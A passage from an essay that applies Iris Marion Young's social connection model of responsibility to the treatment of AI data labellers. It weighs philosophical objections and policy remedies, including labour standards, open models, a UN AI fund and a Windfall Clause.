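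| Rich-country government | High over companies based there | High | Weak, as the workers cannot vote there | Treaties and trade agreements |
| Poor-country government | Can make law, but fears losing jobs | Low | Mixed | Agreements with neighbouring countries |
| User | Very little alone | Varies widely | Weak | Employers, universities and unions |
| Data workers | Little alone | Very low | Very strong | Unions and workers' associations |

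The AI developer should do the most, because it can write minimum contract lengths into its agreements and pay a price that covers them. But it may employ nobody whose job is to do so, and taking responsibility can then mean creating that job. At Young's talk, an IBM employee said she knew of no department in her company with a mandate to deal with injustices in production. Young replied that some companies had ethics offices, though the pressure to act mostly came from outside. Her 2004 article describes a clothing retailer whose spokeswoman, lawyer and sales clerk all do their jobs well, but where no one has the job of protecting workers who try to form a union.

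Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly argue that people who develop technology benefit from unfair global practices and so may have a special reason to help remedy them.

The contractor controls managers, working hours and the handling of complaints. It can recognise a union at little cost, but it may lose its client if it alone raises prices, so it has reason to support rules that also apply to its competitors. Young gave this as a standard argument for labour law, because such law protects decent employers from being undercut by less scrupulous ones.

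A rich country's government can require companies based there to check on their suppliers, and it can let foreign workers sue in its courts. Young saw no excuse for American authorities that failed to enforce labour standards at home, but was more understanding towards poor governments that could not afford enough inspectors. A country that fears losing investment would risk less if its neighbours adopted the same rules at the same time.

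Users differ greatly in privilege, so a consultant in Boston who doubles her income with AI should do more to change the arrangement than a student in Accra who uses a free chatbot. Both have more influence through an institution that buys in bulk than they do alone. In April 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A university could similarly require AI suppliers to name their labelling contractors and publish the terms of employment.

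Young's view gives data workers some responsibility for ending an injustice they suffer, because they have the strongest interest in change and often know best what would help. She cited research that employer-run monitoring of sweatshops was often useless or even harmful when it did not properly involve the workers. This responsibility may seem harsh, but she thought that workers without real freedom to organise could meet it only with outside support. A labeller who stays silent because she needs her next contract has not failed in her responsibility if nobody would protect her.

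### Can someone be guilty of doing nothing?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's separation of responsibility from guilt. Suppose an AI company learns in 2026 that its labellers are afraid to complain. On Young's view, it has a responsibility to help change this. If it has done nothing by 2030, Nussbaum would say it is guilty of failing to act. Beck (2020) agrees in *Two forms of responsibility*, arguing that it makes little sense to tell people they have a responsibility and then rule out blaming them if they ignore it.

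Young accepted part of this, writing in her 2011 book that people "can and should be criticised" for doing nothing or too little. But she thought blame usually makes people defensive, so they look for excuses or someone else to accuse. Beck replies that it is unclear why such criticism could never include blame.

The campaign against sweatshops counts against Young's practical worry. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald argue that blaming Nike and other large companies made it easier to mobilise ordinary shoppers. Pressure on individual companies also gave them some reason to cooperate in schemes such as the Fair Labor Association, though these fell far short of what was needed. The same tactic might work less well against companies the public has never heard of, such as many labelling contractors.

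Some recent writers try to keep Young's focus on structures while making room for blame. Russell (2026) describes "duties of superintendence", which require people to monitor, evaluate and manage social systems. People can deserve blame for neglecting these duties even if they did not directly cause the injustice. By contrast, Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young's model as better suited to structural harms, while accepting that it would be intolerable to excuse everyone.

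Nussbaum's objection is convincing when an agent had a clear opportunity to help. A developer that could have offered year-long contracts and never considered it has little excuse. It is harder to say when ordinary users have done too little, because Young leaves them so much choice about how to act. Beck answers that we can blame someone for doing nothing at all without specifying which action they should have taken.

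### What counts as a connection?

Young's model assigns responsibility to people connected to an injustice, but she never precisely defined "connection." In *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility*, McKeown (2018) finds three possible meanings in Young's work and sees problems with all of them.

An existential connection seems to come from living together in one social world, but McKeown argues that this does not fit Young's claim that people become responsible through what they do. A dependent connection exists when someone relies on the unjust structure. But Young also assigned responsibility to victims, so dependence cannot be what all responsible people have in common. That leaves a causal connection, but Young said that nobody can trace a structural injustice to one person's actions.

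The choice matters most for the farmer in Malawi who has no internet access. If a connection has to be causal, AI companies have no responsibility for her situation under Young's model unless someone shows that their activities make her worse off. If belonging to the same world economy is enough, everyone is connected to her, and connection no longer helps to decide who should act. The labeller's case is easier because her client relies on her work and its purchasing decisions affect her contract.

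Gunnemyr argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. An example from Beck supports the claim that it is not necessary. He imagines a completely isolated country whose government brutally represses its people. Outsiders might have a responsibility to help change its institutions despite having no connection to them. A defender of Young can reply that she was describing only one source of responsibility. On that reading, an AI company might have humanitarian reasons to help the farmer, but these would not depend on Young's model.

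### Those who have power and those who benefit

Beck also points out that Young's parameters can conflict, because the agents with the most power often have the least interest in change. Fossil fuel exporters, for example, have great influence over climate policy and a financial reason to delay it. Young noticed this problem and concluded that less powerful people must pressure the powerful.

McKeown's view implies a heavier burden on powerful agents. If they could end an avoidable injustice, or deliberately keep it going for profit, it seems too mild to say that they share responsibility with their customers. They deserve blame for their own choices. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, also emphasises power, but she means the power that people, including those near the bottom, have to transform the structures they live in. A contractor's labellers could do more by all stopping work on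 the same day than any of them could alone.

Barry and Macdonald think Young gave up on liability too soon. They imagine ten people who push a rock down a hill and crush a car, when any five could have moved it. No individual's push was necessary, but all ten can still be liable. They also describe how activists and lawmakers have extended due diligence to require companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and take reasonable steps to prevent them. A client could then no longer excuse itself by saying it knew nothing about its contractor's staff.

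Another extension, which they take from the legal scholar Gunther Teubner, is network share liability. When a network of companies has clearly caused harm but nobody can trace it to one of them, each pays according to its share of the network. Suppose three clients bought 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a contractor's moderation work, and a court awarded the moderators $1 million. The clients would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The rule would be especially useful when a contractor goes out of business before compensating its workers.

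These extensions cover much of what Young thought liability could not. But on Barry and Macdonald's account, a company is still liable only if it failed to meet some standard of care. When the law permits three-month contracts and every competitor uses them, people first have to establish that the standard itself is too low. Under Young's model, they have a responsibility to do so.

Someone may also benefit from a wrong without having caused it. In *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (2014), Goodin and Barry find the solution fairly straightforward if the beneficiary can return what the victim lost. Otherwise, they suggest that the beneficiary should give up the whole gain, and they consider using public money if this does not fully compensate the victim.

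Suppose a contractor withheld $300 from each of 1,000 labellers and then went bankrupt. Its client didn't know about this but saved $200,000 through the contractor's low prices. On this approach, the client would give up the $200,000, and public funds could supply the remaining $100,000. Under Young's parameter of privilege, the client would instead be expected to help prevent the next case because it has the resources to do so, not because it owes a debt.

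Goodin and Barry's approach is better at compensating people for a definite wrong. It is harder to apply to a lawful short contract, where nobody has stolen a particular sum and the savings may be spread among millions of customers. In their later article, *Responsibility for structural injustice* (2021), Goodin and Barry reject Young's emphasis on forward-looking and collective responsibility, but accept her less developed idea that people should take a stand against structural injustice even if they will probably fail. A user could therefore have reason to object to a company's labour practices before anyone has joined her.

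### Labour standards for data work

A standard for data work could require longer contracts, pay between projects, a living wage and recognition of independent unions. Governments could put these terms into law, or AI developers could include them in agreements with contractors and let independent inspectors check that contractors comply.

In late 2026 most efforts to change the arrangement are voluntary, and no international treaty specific to data work is in force. Fairwork can publish a low score for a company but cannot force it to open its offices to researchers. A bill before Kenya's parliament could even reduce outsourcing firms' liability.

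Paying labellers a living wage would probably add little to a large developer's direct costs. At Sama's lowest salary in 2025, a labeller who worked nine months of the year earned about $2,140. If she received the estimated living wage for rural Kericho in all twelve months, she would earn about $3,200. The difference for 10,000 labellers would be roughly $10.6 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up in Nairobi that pays people to label Swahili recordings would find the increase harder to afford. Higher labour costs might also encourage developers to automate more labelling, which would not slow innovation but could put labellers out of work.

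A wage rule alone would change only how much labellers are paid. A union with the right to negotiate contracts would also give them a say in the terms of their work, so it would address the domination that makes their case fit Young's definition.

One participant at Young's talk worried that universal labour standards might protect well-paid workers in North America and shut out poor ones elsewhere. Young replied that activists should act in solidarity with workers instead of treating them only as victims. This is sensible advice, but the interests of workers in different countries can still conflict. Kenyan labellers might reasonably support a rule that leads a client to cancel its plans to hire in Uganda. Workers from both countries should therefore help write the rule.

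### Wider access to models and computing power

Companies can publish their models for anyone to download, or offer cheap access to models they host. Governments can build shared data centres or pay for local researchers to use foreign ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that several major studies have proposed international partnerships to widen access to computing power and skilled people. They also favour developing new applications with communities that markets have neglected.

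Parts of this already exist, including free chatbots and regional-language models. But the share of notable models that companies release openly is falling, and low-income countries still have very few data centres.

The effect on innovation depends on how AI is shared. If a company gives away its best model, competitors can use its research without paying for it, so investors may invest less in the next one. The company loses much less by giving schools in poor countries a discount, since most of them would never have paid the full price. Public funding for shared computers could increase innovation by letting more researchers take part, though the money would have to come from other uses.

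Open models can change who decides, because a hospital with its own copy no longer depends on the developer, whereas a discount leaves the developer in control. Neither would give a labeller more control over her contract, and neither would help the farmer until she had electricity and a way to use the service.

### A UN-backed fund for AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. The fund could collect money from governments, companies and charities and spend it on computing power, training and local data in countries that cannot afford them. It was still a proposal when Gabriel and Kasirzadeh wrote about it in 2026. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do much of the work of securing the money.

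If the fund raised $3 billion, it would have about $1.50 for each of the roughly 2 billion people who are offline. That is too little to connect them, but it could pay for things that many people can use at once, such as speech recordings in neglected languages or a regional computing centre. Voluntary contributions of this size would hardly affect the leading AI companies' research. A large compulsory levy could affect it more, especially at smaller companies that are not yet profitable.

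If donors chose the projects, the fund would mainly change who receives money. Giving recipient countries real votes on its board would change who makes the decisions. Even then, a farmer would gain a say only if her government listened to her or farmers' groups had their own role.

### Sharing exceptional profits

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Investors and managers may agree more easily to share a fortune they do not yet have. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a related "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to globally beneficial purposes.

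Suppose a company promised to give away 20 per cent of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would pay $200 billion and keep $1.8 trillion. That is about $24 for each person in the world. If the money went only to the 811 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $247 a year. That is 68 cents a day, a large sum for someone who lives on less than $3 a day.

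No company has ever earned $1 trillion in a year, so this promise would currently pay nothing. OpenAI was still reporting large operating losses in late 2026. A lower threshold would produce money sooner but would also take more from companies that need their profits for research.

The effect on innovation should be modest if the threshold is very high. If investors saw one chance in a hundred of a $2 trillion profit, the promise would reduce the company's expected profit by $2 billion a year. Investors would lose money only if they had already become extremely rich. But a company that made the promise alone might find it harder to raise money than a competitor that did not, so it would be easier for several companies to commit together.

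A company with trillions of dollars might also try to escape its promise. A binding contract would help, but someone would need the authority and the money to enforce it. A tax would be easier to enforce, but the government that collected it might spend all the revenue at home.

Profit sharing would mainly change who is paid. The company would still decide what to build, whom to hire and on what terms, unless the agreement also gave outsiders a role in those decisions. A labeller might welcome her $24 from the trust but would still have to worry whether her contract would be renewed next month.
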